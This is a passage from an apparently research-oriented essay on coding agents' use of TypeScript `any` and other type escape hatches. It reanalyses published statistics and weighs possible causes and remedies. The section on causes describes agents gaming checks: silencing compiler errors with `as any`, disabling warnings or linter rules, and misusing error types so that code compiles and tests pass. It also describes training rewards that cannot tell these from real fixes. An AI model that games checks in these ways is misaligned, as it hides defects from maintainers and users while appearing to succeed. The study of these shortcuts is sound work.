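`agentic` is 1 for an agentic pull request and 0 for a human one. With the coefficient of log(lines) fixed at 1, the model compares the two groups' `any`s per line. If the coefficient *c* is instead estimated from the data, doubling the lines multiplies the expected count by 2 to the power of *c*. In both versions, *e* to the power of *b* is the expected count for an agentic pull request divided by the expected count for a human one of the same length.

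The value of *c* can matter a great deal. In the invented example, the agentic pull requests are five times as long as the human ones. If every pull request had the average length for its group, the ratio at equal length would be 9 divided by 5 to the power of *c*:

| *c* | Doubling the lines multiplies `any`s by | Agent-to-human ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
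| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

For `any`, *c* is probably below 1 if long pull requests contain a lot of text, styling or data with few types in it. Dividing by lines would then overcorrect and make agents look better than they are. Estimating *c* requires the length and `any` count of each pull request, not just group totals, and enough variation in length within each group.

*A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (2021) uses a model of this kind to relate the number of security issues in a package to its lines of code, with the coefficient left free. It fits a separate model using the number of files instead, because files and lines rise together and their effects would be hard to separate in a single model. Both models are negative binomial regressions, a variant of Poisson regression for counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows.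 The `any` counts probably need this variant too, since most human pull requests have none and a few pull requests may have dozens.

*Testing with Coding Agents* also estimates the effect of length, using the logarithm of the number of changed lines. For net changes in smells, it includes separate terms for the amounts of new and modified test code. The same separation would make sense for `any`, because an author can remove an `any` only from existing code.

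An estimated coefficient can also show that a measure of size is poor. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) re-examines a study of programming languages and bugs that measured a project's size by all the lines ever inserted into it. The paper calls an adjustment for size essential when projects differ widely, but it found that inserted lines predicted bugs only weakly. Their estimated effect was between −0.01 and 0.06, so they may have no effect. Dividing the bug count by inserted lines would not have revealed this.

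Whether to adjust for length depends on why agentic pull requests are longer. If developers give agents bigger tasks, the extra length comes from the tasks, and the comparison should adjust for it. If agents write more code for the same task, the extra length is part of what the agent does, and adjusting for it hides some of the agent's effect. Statisticians would then call length a mediator, a step between cause and outcome. *Does class size matter?* (2021) treats size this way when it relates design measurements of code to defects, and separates the effect that runs through size from the rest. For agents, both explanations are probably true to some extent. Giving agents and humans the same tasks would separate the two explanations, because any remaining difference in length would come from the author.

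A regression is also unreliable where the two groups barely overlap in length. If nearly all of an agent's pull requests have more than 300 lines and nearly all the human ones have fewer than 100, the estimated number of `any`s in a 400-line human pull request is extrapolated mostly from much shorter ones. Plotting the lengths of both groups would show this lack of overlap. The researcher can then limit the comparison to the lengths that both groups share, and report how many pull requests that leaves out.

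## Stating the size of the difference

Lee and colleagues report the size of the gap in `any` as both a ratio of nine between the averages and a Cohen's *d* of 0.32. The gap looks much larger as a ratio because most pull requests probably add no `any` and a few add many.

### Recovering the spread from the published figures

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread within the groups. Turning the formula round gives that spread, which the paper doesn't report:

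```text
difference between the averages = 2.16 − 0.24 = 1.92
pooled standard deviation       = 1.92 / 0.32 = 6.0
```

The human counts probably vary much less than this, so the standard deviation of the agentic counts must be higher, at about 7.3. If `any`s turned up at random and at the same rate in every agentic pull request, the standard deviation would be about 1.5. Counts can't go below zero, so a standard deviation far above the average of 2.16 means that most agentic pull requests have few `any`s or none, while some have many, and at least one must have more than 20.

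The same arithmetic shows that a single extreme pull request can't have produced the whole difference. With a pooled standard deviation of 6, the squared distances from the group averages add up to about 29,200 (36 × 812), so no count can be more than 171 (√29,200) above its group's average. Removing an agentic pull request with 173 `any`s would leave the others with an average of 1.85, still 7.7 times the human average. Bringing the agents' average down to the human one would require removing at least 35 or so of the 545 agentic pull requests, though all 35 could come from a single project.

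The paper also omits the presence rates, but a negative binomial distribution gives a rough estimate. It has a parameter *k* for the extra variation, and a *k* of about 11 reproduces the agents' spread:

```text
variance        = average + k × average²       (53 ≈ 2.16 + 11 × 2.16²)
share with none = (1 + k × average)^(−1/k)

agents: (1 + 11 × 2.16)^(−1/11) ≈ 0.75
humans: (1 + 11 × 0.24)^(−1/11) ≈ 0.89
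```

By this estimate, about 25% of the agentic and 11% of the human pull requests added an `any`. This requires *k* to be the same for both groups, which nobody has checked, so the real rates may differ. But we can use the estimate to compare the usual measures.

### One difference, several numbers

*A* is the agentic group, *H* is the human group, *n* is the number of pull requests, and *p* is the presence rate. A "pair" is one agentic pull request and one human pull request.

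```text
ratio of means = average of A / average of H
Cohen's d      = (average of A − average of H) / pooled standard deviation
Mann-Whitney U = pairs where A is higher + ½ × tied pairs
Cliff's delta  = (pairs where A is higher − pairs where H is higher) / all pairs
               = 2U / (n_A × n_H) − 1
odds ratio     = [p_A / (1 − p_A)] / [p_H / (1 − p_H)]
rate ratio     = e^b, where log(expected count) = a + b × agentic
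```

| Measure | Value for `any` | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 9.0 | Whether many pull requests or a few heavy ones cause the gap |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.32 | The number of `any`s, and the shape of the distribution |
| Cliff's delta | about 0.15 (estimated) | How many more `any`s the higher pull request has |
| Odds ratio | about 2.7 (estimated) | Every `any` after the first |
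| Rate ratio | 9.0 without adjustments | Whether agents add `any` more often or add more at a time |

A few extreme cases can largely determine a ratio of means. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) counted test smells before and after each pull request in AIDev. For one smell, the "unknown test", agentic pull requests added 4.1 on average and human ones 1.9. The largest increase was 7,624. If the agentic average covers all 2,821 agentic pull requests with tests, removing the pull request with that increase lowers the average to about 1.4, below the human average.

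The ratio is also imprecise because the human total is small, about 65 `any`s. With the spread estimated above, the 95% interval for the ratio of 9 is about 5 to 16, even if all the pull requests are independent.

Cohen's *d* has nearly the opposite weakness, because heavy pull requests also raise the standard deviation in its denominator. *d* is easiest to interpret for bell-shaped data. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, puts *d* on raw counts in a footnote and warns that it is misleading for skewed counts with many zeros.

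Cliff's delta avoids this problem by using only the order of the values. A pair with 50 `any`s against none counts the same as a pair with one against none. For a rare construct, as with Kraishan's security smells, delta is therefore close to the difference between the presence rates:

```text
delta = p_A − p_H + p_A × p_H × delta among pull requests with at least one
      ≈ 0.25 − 0.11 + 0.03 × (something between −1 and 1)
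```

Researchers often sort deltas into bands. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026) uses a common set, in which values up to 0.147 are negligible, up to 0.33 small, up to 0.474 medium, and anything higher large. These labels work poorly for rare constructs. If no human pull requests contained `any` and 25% of agentic ones did, delta would be 0.25, which counts as small.

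In published comparisons of agents and humans, delta can be small even when the averages differ considerably. In the data of Milanese and colleagues, test code made up 32.7% of all the lines changed in agentic pull requests and 18.5% in human ones, but the delta between individual pull requests was a negligible 0.053. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found a median of one comment on both agentic and human pull requests. The averages were 2.24 and 1.54, with a delta of 0.137, and a few agentic pull requests with very long discussions seem to explain the gap. Delta is the wrong measure for a maintainer who has to answer every comment or fix every `any`, because that work depends on the total, but it is better than the ratio for predicting what the next pull request will look like.

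People often misread an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. In the TypeScript study, maintainers accepted 45.8% of agentic pull requests and 25.3% of human ones. The agents' acceptance rate is 1.8 times the humans' rate, but the odds ratio is 2.5. The two ratios are close only when both acceptance rates are low.

A negative binomial regression with no other variables just returns the ratio of means, so its value lies in the adjustments for length and project. A two-part model, also called a hurdle model, goes further. One part estimates whether a pull request has any `any` at all, and the other estimates how many it has if it has at least one. With the estimated presence rates, the ninefold ratio splits like this:

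```text
9.0 ≈ 2.3 (presence rate: 25% against 11%)
    × 4.0 (`any`s where there is at least one: 8.6 against 2.2)
```

If these estimates are roughly right, a minority of agentic pull requests contain many uses of `any`, and reviewers would do better to look for those pull requests than to distrust all agentic ones equally.

### What the p-value implies

The Mann-Whitney test compares *U* with the value it would have on average if authorship made no difference, which is half of all pairs. The reported p-value can therefore be turned back into a Cliff's delta. If the test used all 814 pull requests:

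```text
all pairs                  = 545 × 269 = 146,605
standard deviation of U    = √(146,605 × 815 / 12) ≈ 3,155
p = 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ means U is about 5.17 standard deviations above half of all pairs
delta                      = 2 × 5.17 × 3,155 / 146,605 ≈ 0.22
```

This delta is an upper limit because the formula for the standard deviation assumes no ties. Ties reduce the standard deviation, which reduces the delta that a given p-value implies. If about 79% of the pull requests have no `any`, as estimated above, delta falls to about 0.16. That is close to the value calculated from the estimated presence rates, so those rates are at least compatible with the published test.

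A ninefold ratio is compatible with a delta of 0.22 or less. A very small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large, since p also shrinks as the sample grows.

The limit on delta can also be used to check the statement that agents are "9 times more likely" to introduce `any`. If agents' presence rate were nine times the human rate, the difference would be eight times the human rate. That difference can't be much more than 0.22, so the human rate could be at most about 2.8%, and all of the roughly 65 human `any`s would have to come from about seven pull requests. This is possible, but unlikely enough that nobody should repeat the statement without seeing the presence rates.

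### Two figures to check

Two other statistics in the paper are hard to reconcile with a sample of 814. Neither concerns the `any` counts.

For the difference in acceptance rates, Lee and colleagues report a chi-square of 27.52 and Cramér's *V* of 0.32. Chi-square measures how far a table of counts departs from what one would expect if authorship and acceptance were unrelated. Cramér's *V* turns it into an effect size between 0 and 1. For a comparison of two groups:

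```text
V = √(chi-square / n)

n for V = 0.32:  27.52 / 0.32² ≈ 269
V for n = 814:   √(27.52 / 814) ≈ 0.18
```

The reported chi-square and *V* fit a sample of between 260 and 277, allowing for rounding in *V*. A table rebuilt from the published acceptance rates, with about 250 of 545 agentic and 68 of 269 human pull requests accepted, gives a chi-square of 32.1 and a *V* of 0.20. All three versions show a clear gap in acceptance, but their effect sizes are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.32.

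The other figure is the difference in advanced features, with a *d* of 1.45 and a p-value below 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. For bell-shaped data, a *d* of 1.45 means that the agentic pull request has the higher count in about 85% of pairs. With 545 and 269 pull requests, *U* would then be about 16 standard deviations from its expected value, for a p-value near 10⁻⁵⁸. The reported bound is consistent with this but more than fifty orders of magnitude higher. A p-value just under the bound would fit two groups of about 22 observations each, so the unit of the test and the number of units need to be checked in the replication package.

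### Pull requests from the same project

The Mann-Whitney test treats every pull request as independent. But pull requests to the same project share compiler settings, reviewers and existing code, and those by the same developer reflect that person's habits. If a project allows `any`, its twentieth pull request adds less information than the first one from a new project.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how strongly such a grouping matters. It is the variation between projects divided by the total variation:

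```text
ICC              = variance between projects / (variance between + variance within)
design effect    = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC
effective sample = number of pull requests / design effect
```

Here *m* is the average number of pull requests per project, weighted so that large projects count for more. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found an ICC of 0.39 for how long agentic pull requests wait to be merged or closed. Nobody seems to have published an ICC for `any`, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many projects or developers their sample covers. With an ICC of 0.2 and five pull requests per project, the design effect would be 1.8. The 814 pull requests would then be equivalent to about 452 independent ones, and the p-value for `any` would rise from 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.0001. With an ICC of 0.39 and ten pull requests per project, the p-value would be about 0.015. The difference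 would stop being significant at the usual 5% level only if the design effect reached about 7.

This formula describes the worst case, in which each project has pull requests from only one kind of author. Where a project has both, researchers can compare them within the project and lose less precision. The finding would therefore probably hold after adjusting for clustering, but the evidence for it would be much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

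A single very large project can widen a confidence interval more than many medium-sized ones. If one project supplied 100 of the 814 pull requests and the other 714 each came from a different project, the weighted *m* would be 13, although the plain average is barely above 1. AIDev contains such projects. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, report that the largest has 8,911 pull requests, more than a quarter of the curated agentic ones. When they allowed for clustering by project, every interval became wider, in one case by a factor of 14, as much as if the sample had been about 200 times smaller.

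Gao and Chen calculated these intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which works for almost any statistic. For the `any` ratio, a researcher would randomly draw as many projects as the original sample had, with replacement, keep all the pull requests from each project drawn, and calculate the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If only a handful of projects hold all the human `any`s, some repetitions will include none of those projects and the ratio will be infinite, which would suggest that the data can't support a precise ratio.

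Another remedy is to add a random effect for each project to the regression:

```text
log(expected `any`s) = a + b × agentic + c × log(lines) + u_project
```

The model treats each project's offset *u* as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. Unlike separate project baselines, this lets projects with only one kind of author contribute to *b*. But *b* then rests partly on comparisons between different projects, which are confounded by other differences between those projects. A second random effect can account for differences between developers, since Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests under the developer's own account.

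Clustering matters even more for comparisons between agents. *VeeReview* gave every pull request in its sample the label of the most common agent in its project. This changed only 139 of the 3,648 labels, because few projects use more than one agent. A comparison of Cursor with Codex is therefore almost entirely a comparison of one set of projects with another. Cursor added 2.46 `any`s for each one it removed and Codex added 2.34, a small gap that could easily come from differences between the projects.

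A large number of observations cannot make up for a small number of projects. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 25 pull requests and treated the pull request, not the run, as the unit of analysis. If agents and humans differ in only four projects, all in the same direction, an exact test by project cannot produce a p-value below 2 / 2⁴ = 0.125, however many pull requests those projects contain.

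### Many comparisons

A study of type constructs can involve dozens of tests if it compares each of five agents with humans on `any`, type assertions, non-null assertions, suppression comments and each advanced feature. Even if agents and humans didn't differ at all, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰).

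The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version is at least as sensitive, and often more so. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Milanese and colleagues used Holm's correction for six categories of change to software tests, and three of the differences remained significant.

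Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion about individual agents. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, the odds that maintainers merged a pull request were 1.57 times as high for Codex as for Cursor. On its own, that comparison would have a p-value of about 0.025. Adjusting for all ten pairs of agents raised the p-value to 0.16.

If the pull requests were independent, the main `any` result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 200,000 tests. The same correction cannot be applied to the findings for single agents and single features, because Lee and colleagues give no p-values for them.

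### A result that one file reversed

The pilot study in *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) is a cautionary example. AIRA scans for code that conceals its own failures, for instance by catching an error and reporting success anyway, but it doesn't count escape hatches. Parris scanned 100 TypeScript files from agentic pull requests and 100 human-written ones. The agents' files averaged 0.15 severe findings each and the human files 0.32, so the agents' code appeared to be twice as safe.

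But the human files came from only six projects, and one file held 22 of the 32 human findings. Without that file, the human rate was 10 findings in 99 files, or 0.101 per file, and the ag    rate was 1.5 times the human rate.

The new direction of the difference was no more reliable than the old one. Parris drew six of the 55 agentic projects at random, 5,000 times, and their average equalled or exceeded the corrected human rate in 51% of the draws. He also reports removing an extreme file only from the human group. A rule set in advance for both groups, such as a limit on the number of findings counted per file, would have been fairer.

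Parris then built a larger comparison with 317 TypeScript files in each group, matched by size, and took at most four human files from any project. The agents' files averaged 0.319 severe findings (about 101 in total) and the human files 0.224 (about 71), a ratio of 1.42. If the findings were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.05 to 1.93. Findings cluster in files and projects, so the true interval is wider and may well include 1.

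The `any` result is sturdier than this, since no single pull request can account for it. Whether a single project could is unknown.

### What a study should publish

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the absolute difference in natural units first, then the relative difference and a standardised effect size, and the p-value last. For `any`, that means giving "1.92 more per pull request" before the factor of nine.

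Researchers should also show how much the result depends on their choice of model. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which studies references in review comments, estimates the same ratio between agents and humans in many ways and marks which analyses were post hoc. A comparison within the same project and month gave 1.06 (interval 0.92 to 1.22), while a model of references per comment gave 1.24 (interval 1.09 to 1.40). A paper that reported only the first would have found no clear difference, and one that reported only the second would have found a significant one.

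| What to publish for each group or comparison | In the TypeScript study |
|---|---|
| Number of pull requests, projects and developers | 545 and 269 pull requests; the rest missing |
| Presence rate | Missing; perhaps 25% and 11% |
| Average, standard deviation, median, 90th percentile and maximum | Averages of 2.16 and 0.24 |
| Average among pull requests with at least one `any` | Missing |
| Added lines and type positions | Missing |
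| Difference and ratio, with intervals from resampling whole projects | 1.92 and 9.0, without intervals |
| Rate ratio adjusted for length and project | Missing |
| Cliff's delta | Missing; at most about 0.22 |
| Results without the largest pull request and without the largest project | Missing |
| p-value, with the unit of the test and the number of tests | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷; the rest missing |

Most of these numbers take minutes to compute from a table with one row per pull request, listing its project, developer, author type, added lines, type positions, and `any`s added and removed. Publishing that table would also let other researchers try models missing from the original paper.

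## Why coding agents use escape hatches

Counting every escape hatch wouldn't show why agents write `any`. Lee and colleagues think that agents put a successful build first, but several other explanations fit the same counts. Each explanation predicts escape hatches in different places, so records of how agents worked could help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Where escape hatches should be most common | What should reduce them |
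|---|---|---|
| Training rewards code that compiles and passes tests | Right after a compiler error | Rewards or checks that treat an escape hatch as a failure |
| The agent hasn't seen the type it needs | Where another file or a library defines the type | Giving the agent the definition |
| The model repeats habits from its training data | In first drafts, before any compiler error | An explicit rule, or training on strictly typed code |
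| The agent imitates the surrounding project | In files that already contain many | Cleaning up those files |
| The task requires them | In migrations from JavaScript, whoever does the work | Different tasks |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same `any`. An agent might fail to find a type, get a compiler error as a result, and silence the error in the way most common in its training data.

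### One error, two ways out

An agent works in a loop. It edits the code, runs the compiler and the tests, reads the output and edits again. *Opera* (2026), which describes a system where a second model criticises an agent's work, includes a typical case from the web client of the e-mail service Proton Mail. A function had to accept any text as a label and check whether it was one of the built-in labels. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

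```ts
const known = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS);
if (known.includes(labelID)) { /* built-in label */ }
// Error TS2345: labelID can be any text, but the list
// accepts only MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS values.
```

`MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS` is an enum, a fixed set of named values. The compiler infers that `known` can hold only those values, and it refuses to search the list for arbitrary text. The agent fixed a related error, then searched the file of constants and ran the compiler again. Eight turns after the compiler had first printed the error, it was still there. The critic traced it to the inferred type of the list and proposed declaring the list as ordinary text:

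```ts
const known: readonly string[] = Object.values(MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS);
if (known.includes(labelID)) { /* built-in label */ }
```

This agent didn't use an escape hatch, but one would have ended the error in a single edit:

```ts
if (known.includes(labelID as any)) { /* built-in label */ }
```

The critic's repair removes the error because the compiler then compares text with text, while `as any` removes it by making the compiler skip the comparison. Both versions compile to the same JavaScript, so no test that runs the program can distinguish them. A reward based only on the build and the tests would give both repairs the same score, and `as any` takes much less work to find.

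If someone later changes `labelID` to a number, the critic's version stops compiling. The version with `as any` still compiles, but the program silently treats every label as custom.

### Habits and the easiest repair

Some evidence on training comes from ArkTS, a stricter relative of TypeScript in which `any` is a compile error. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that most of a base model's compile failures broke rules specific to ArkTS, particularly the ban on `any`. After further training, errors involving `any` fell significantly, and the model wrote explicit interfaces instead. The base model was evidently repeating a pattern from TypeScript. Since training made that pattern less common, a general inability to write proper types can't have been the whole problem.

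Justin Le (2026), a programmer who works with agents, describes something similar in *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*. He writes about Haskell, whose compiler can warn when code handles only some of the possible cases. He reports that models often turn off the warning for the whole file instead of handling the missing case, and that they add comments exempting code from HLint, a Haskell linter. In their visible reasoning, models tend to introduce such steps with "the simplest approach is". Le accepts that suppressing a warning is sometimes right, but says that models do it as the easy way out "99% of the time", a figure that reflects his impression from his own projects rather than a count.

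Le also describes evasions that a search for escape hatches would miss. Suppose a program's error type has a case for an unknown user but none for an invalid group, which a new function needs to report. Adding a case means updating other code, so the model puts the text "Invalid group" into the unknown-user case. The compiler accepts this without any suppression, but the program now reports the wrong kind of error. If agents do the same in TypeScript, a ban on `any` could lower the number of escape hatches without improving the types.

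He blames both a preference for low effort and training on large amounts of untyped code. His examples fit either cause. A record of when the suppression appeared would help distinguish them. If `any` is in the model's first draft, it probably comes from training, whereas an `any` added after three failed repairs is probably a shortcut to get past the compiler.

### Suppressions that the task required

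Old JavaScript contains many patterns that a type checker rejects, and an agent told not to change the program's behavior may have to suppress the errors. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) tested this situation on two company-owned server projects with 81,000 lines of JavaScript. Its agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, add types in comments, which the TypeScript compiler can check without changing the code. After each edit, a script compares the compiled program with the original and alerts the agent if they differ.

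When an agent can't resolve an error without changing the program's behaviour, it inserts a `@ts-expect-error` comment. If the error points to a real bug, the comment marks it for a person to look at. If the code is valid but impossible to type as written, the comment explains why. These are the results, averaged over three runs:

| Project | Type errors at the start | Necessary suppressions | Avoidable suppressions |
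|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 lines | 570 | 327 | 26 |
| 6,000 lines | 63 | 56 | 0 |
| Both | 633 | 383 | 26 |

The agents dealt with all 633 errors in about 20 minutes, for $25. The same job had taken an experienced TypeScript developer a full working day.

Counting every suppression as a fault would give the agents 409 faults, about 16 times the 26 that Pohle considered avoidable. The other 383 were necessary only under the rules of this task, since a developer with permission to fix the bugs could have removed the errors properly. Any that marked a real bug for review were useful, but the paper doesn't report how many did. It also doesn't explain how Pohle decided which suppressions were necessary, or state how many the human developer had used.

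The avoidable suppressions came mostly from failing to trace errors to their source. In some cases, a single mistake caused errors in several places, and the agent suppressed each error instead of fixing the mistake. One missed cause can therefore add several escape hatches to a count. Pohle counted only suppression comments, so his table would not include errors that an agent cleared by declaring a value as `any`.

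*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent for Java that first decides whether a warning is a real problem, then fixes it if it is and suppresses it if it isn't. The agent prefers a comment on a single line to an annotation on a whole class, because the annotation could also hide warnings about code added later. By that standard, `@ts-expect-error` on one line is better than an `any` that spreads through a function.

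Pohle's figures suggest how much differences in tasks could distort a comparison between agents and humans. A single migration can add hundreds of suppressions, while most human pull requests in the TypeScript study added no `any`.

### Can models work out the right type?

In 2025, inability to write well-typed code was a more convincing explanation for escape hatches. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short TypeScript exercises. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

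Their remedy checks types while the model is writing code. A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a character or a short string of characters. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system draws one and checks whether the program so far, with that token added, could still become a well-typed program. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

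Suppose the code so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. `parseInt` requires text, so the system rejects the continuation `, 10)` as a type error. It accepts `.toString()`, which turns the number into text. Without this constraint, CodeLlama 34B, one of the models tested, generated the faulty continuation.

An ordinary type checker can't do this job because it checks finished programs and would reject almost any half-written line. Mündler and colleagues built a parser that tracks the variables and types seen so far. When an expression has the wrong type, the parser searches for operations that would lead to the right one. For instance, if the code needs text but the expression is a number, the parser can find that calling `toString` on the number gives text.

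The method cut compile errors by more than half. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, and successful repairs of code that didn't compile rose by 37%. Small models of that generation evidently made many type errors that guidance could prevent. However, the guarantee covers only whether the code compiles, so in a language that includes `any`, code full of `any` would pass too.

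Newer models need much less help. In *Prompt Less, Infer More*, Oh, Pradel and Oh (2026) removed type annotations from 12 popular Python projects and asked models to restore them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the developers' own type, apart from differences in notation. GPT-5.5 got 92.71% right with the open-source coding assistant Aider and 93.09% with SALT, the researchers' own system. This test covered 1,606 annotations in a sample of a tenth of the files. The other files kept their types, which made the task easier. Three weaker models scored between 72% and 84% with Aider on a harder version with every annotation removed.

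GPT-5.5 recovers 93% of the developers' types, so it can usually find a better type than `any`. It may have seen some of these projects in training, and they are in Python, not TypeScript. Even so, lack of ability explains less of the use of escape hatches than it did for the agents in the TypeScript study, which date from 2025 or earlier.

The same experiment gives the most direct evidence that missing information leads to more `Any`. SALT follows values through the whole project without running it, from each function to the functions it calls and back. It fills in the types it can determine this way and gives the model short hints about the rest. With the three weaker models, Aider wrote 82.3% more standalone `Any` annotations than SALT. The developers had written a different type in about 67% of Aider's cases and 49% of SALT's, so Aider produced about two and a half times as many mistaken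 `Any` annotations.

Part of that reduction came from types that SALT filled in without using the model, so hints alone may have a smaller effect. Showing an agent the right definition also won't always be enough, because Oh and colleagues found cases where the model had the information and didn't use it. In one, the model was given calling code that passed either a `Path` object or nothing, but it reasoned that the value was a "certificate file path" and predicted text, the usual way to represent a file path.

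Complicated types cause a different problem. In *In Support Of Shitty Types* (August 2025), Armin Ronacher, the creator of the Python web framework Flask, describes giving agents the type declarations of TanStack Router, a TypeScript library that makes heavy use of advanced types. He found the models utterly confused, and when they ran into type errors they tried all kinds of changes, none of which helped. They did much better with Go, whose type system is simpler. Ronacher was writing just after AIDev's data ends, so his account applies to the generation of models in the TypeScript study, though it may not apply to current ones. If he is right, agents' escape hatches in that study should cluster around libraries with complex types, which researchers could check in the existing pull requests.

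### Instructions, lint rules and language servers

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the usual remedies reduces the use of escape hatches. Evidence on related questions suggests that some remedies would help more than others.

Many projects keep written instructions for agents in a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such a file in 40.8% of popular TypeScript projects, the highest share of the 13 languages examined. Across all languages, 74.4% of projects with such files included rules about code conventions. That category is too broad to show how many projects forbid `any`.

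Agents have reason to give instruction files more weight than the surrounding code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that Claude Code puts `CLAUDE.md` near the start of the conversation, with a note that its instructions override default behaviour. The project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file. A rule against `any` might therefore outweigh a hundred existing uses of `any` in the same folder, and an outdated line that permits `any` could have as much influence.

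*Agent READMEs* (2025) observed that code committed after projects adopted such files tended to follow their rules, including one that told agents to prefer type hints. But maintainers who write down a rule may also enforce it in review, so this doesn't show that the files caused the code to follow the rules.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes a controlled test on two TypeScript projects. The instruction file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. In the main test condition, 67.7% of functions had the comment, compared with none of 1,669 functions without the file. Compliance varied with the task, from 71.3% when agents built a new analytics page to 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. It also tended to fall as a session went on. The length of the file and the position of the rule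 made no detectable difference.

Agents would probably follow a rule against `any` less reliably than a rule to add a comment, because adding a comment takes almost no work, while avoiding `any` may mean tracing a type through several files. Compliance was lower for later functions in a long session, so those would need the most attention.

A linter applies its rules every time, even when the model misses an instruction. For this reason, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating in an instruction file what a linter already checks. But an agent can satisfy the linter without improving the types. In the Proton Mail example, the rule against explicit `any` would reject `labelID as any` but accept `labelID as MAILBOX_LABEL_IDS`, an assertion that is false for every custom label. The agent could also disable the rule with a comment. Le uses hooks, scripts that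 run after each edit, to forbid such comments, and wants a person to add the rare justified ones.

A language server is a program that gives a code editor the location of a name's definition and the type of a value. It could give agents the information they miss, if they used it. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave Claude models a choice between a language server and plain text search. The models used the server for at most 6% of searches when finding the file to change, and for about half when listing every use of a function. On a Python project, the server gave no false matches, while about a quarter of the text search's matches were false. Neither method found more than about two-thirds of the real uses. More precise searches might have prevented some of Pohle's avoidable suppressions, but Xu didn't count types, and Ronacher saw little benefit from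 language servers in his trials.

Running a type checker during the task could either reduce or increase the use of escape hatches, because it alerts the agent to mistakes but also produces the errors that escape hatches silence. *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a talk by the team behind the Python type checker Pyrefly, reports that agents with a checker completed about 84% of tasks in well-typed code, up from 80% without one. In poorly typed code, the checker brought no meaningful gain, and agents often tried to clear type errors in neighbouring code instead of doing the task.

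Feedback also worked best when it came after every edit. When the checker ran only at the end, the models never went back to fix anything. Ronacher also found late checks wasteful, but he warned that checking after every edit fills up the model's limited context. Neither account includes counts of fixed and suppressed errors.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A controlled experiment would give agents the same TypeScript tasks from the same starting code and change one condition at a time.

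| What to vary | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Compiler feedback after every edit, or no access to the compiler | More escape hatches with feedback: agents use them to silence errors |
| Relevant type definitions in the prompt, or left for the agent to find | Fewer with definitions: agents lacked information |
| Existing `any`s left in the project, or replaced with proper types | Fewer in the cleaned project: agents imitate their surroundings |
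| A written rule against escape hatches, or none | Fewer with the rule: agents can avoid them but don't by default |

These four choices combine into 16 conditions. With 40 tasks and two runs of each task per condition, the experiment would need 1,280 sessions, fewer than the 1,650 that McMillan ran. He used only five tasks on his main project, and compliance varied more between tasks than between versions of the instruction file, so it would be better to run many tasks than to repeat a few many times. Another comparison could add a lint rule that blocks `any`, to see whether agents switch to type assertions.

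The tasks should include new features, bug fixes and migrations from JavaScript, and human developers should do a sample of them. If the developers use as many escape hatches in the migrations as the agents do, the cause is the kind of task.

For each session, researchers would count each kind of escape hatch per type position and record whether each one appeared in the first draft or after a compiler error. Reviewers who don't know the author or the condition would then judge whether each one was necessary. They would also have to look for the kind of misused types Le describes, because an agent could otherwise appear to improve by replacing escape hatches with misused types.

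Researchers can't test the effect of training rewards by changing the prompt or the tools, but they could do so by training two copies of an open-weight model on the same tasks. Both copies would earn a reward for code that builds and passes the tests, but one would lose part of it for each unnecessary escape hatch. If that copy wrote far fewer unnecessary escape hatches and solved as many tasks, the usual reward would be a likely cause of them, and changing it would be a practical remedy.

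## What type-unsafe code says about the reliability of coding models

A team deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know how often an `any` leads to a failure, regardless of why the agent wrote it. For example, one agent changed `greeting(user: User)` to `greeting(user: any)` so that it could read a nickname. A customer would see a crash only if the `any` hid a real mistake, the tests and reviewers missed it, and a user without a nickname opened the page.

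```text
failures = new `any`s
         × share that hide a mistake
         × share of those mistakes that tests and reviewers miss
         × share of the missed mistakes that users trigger
```

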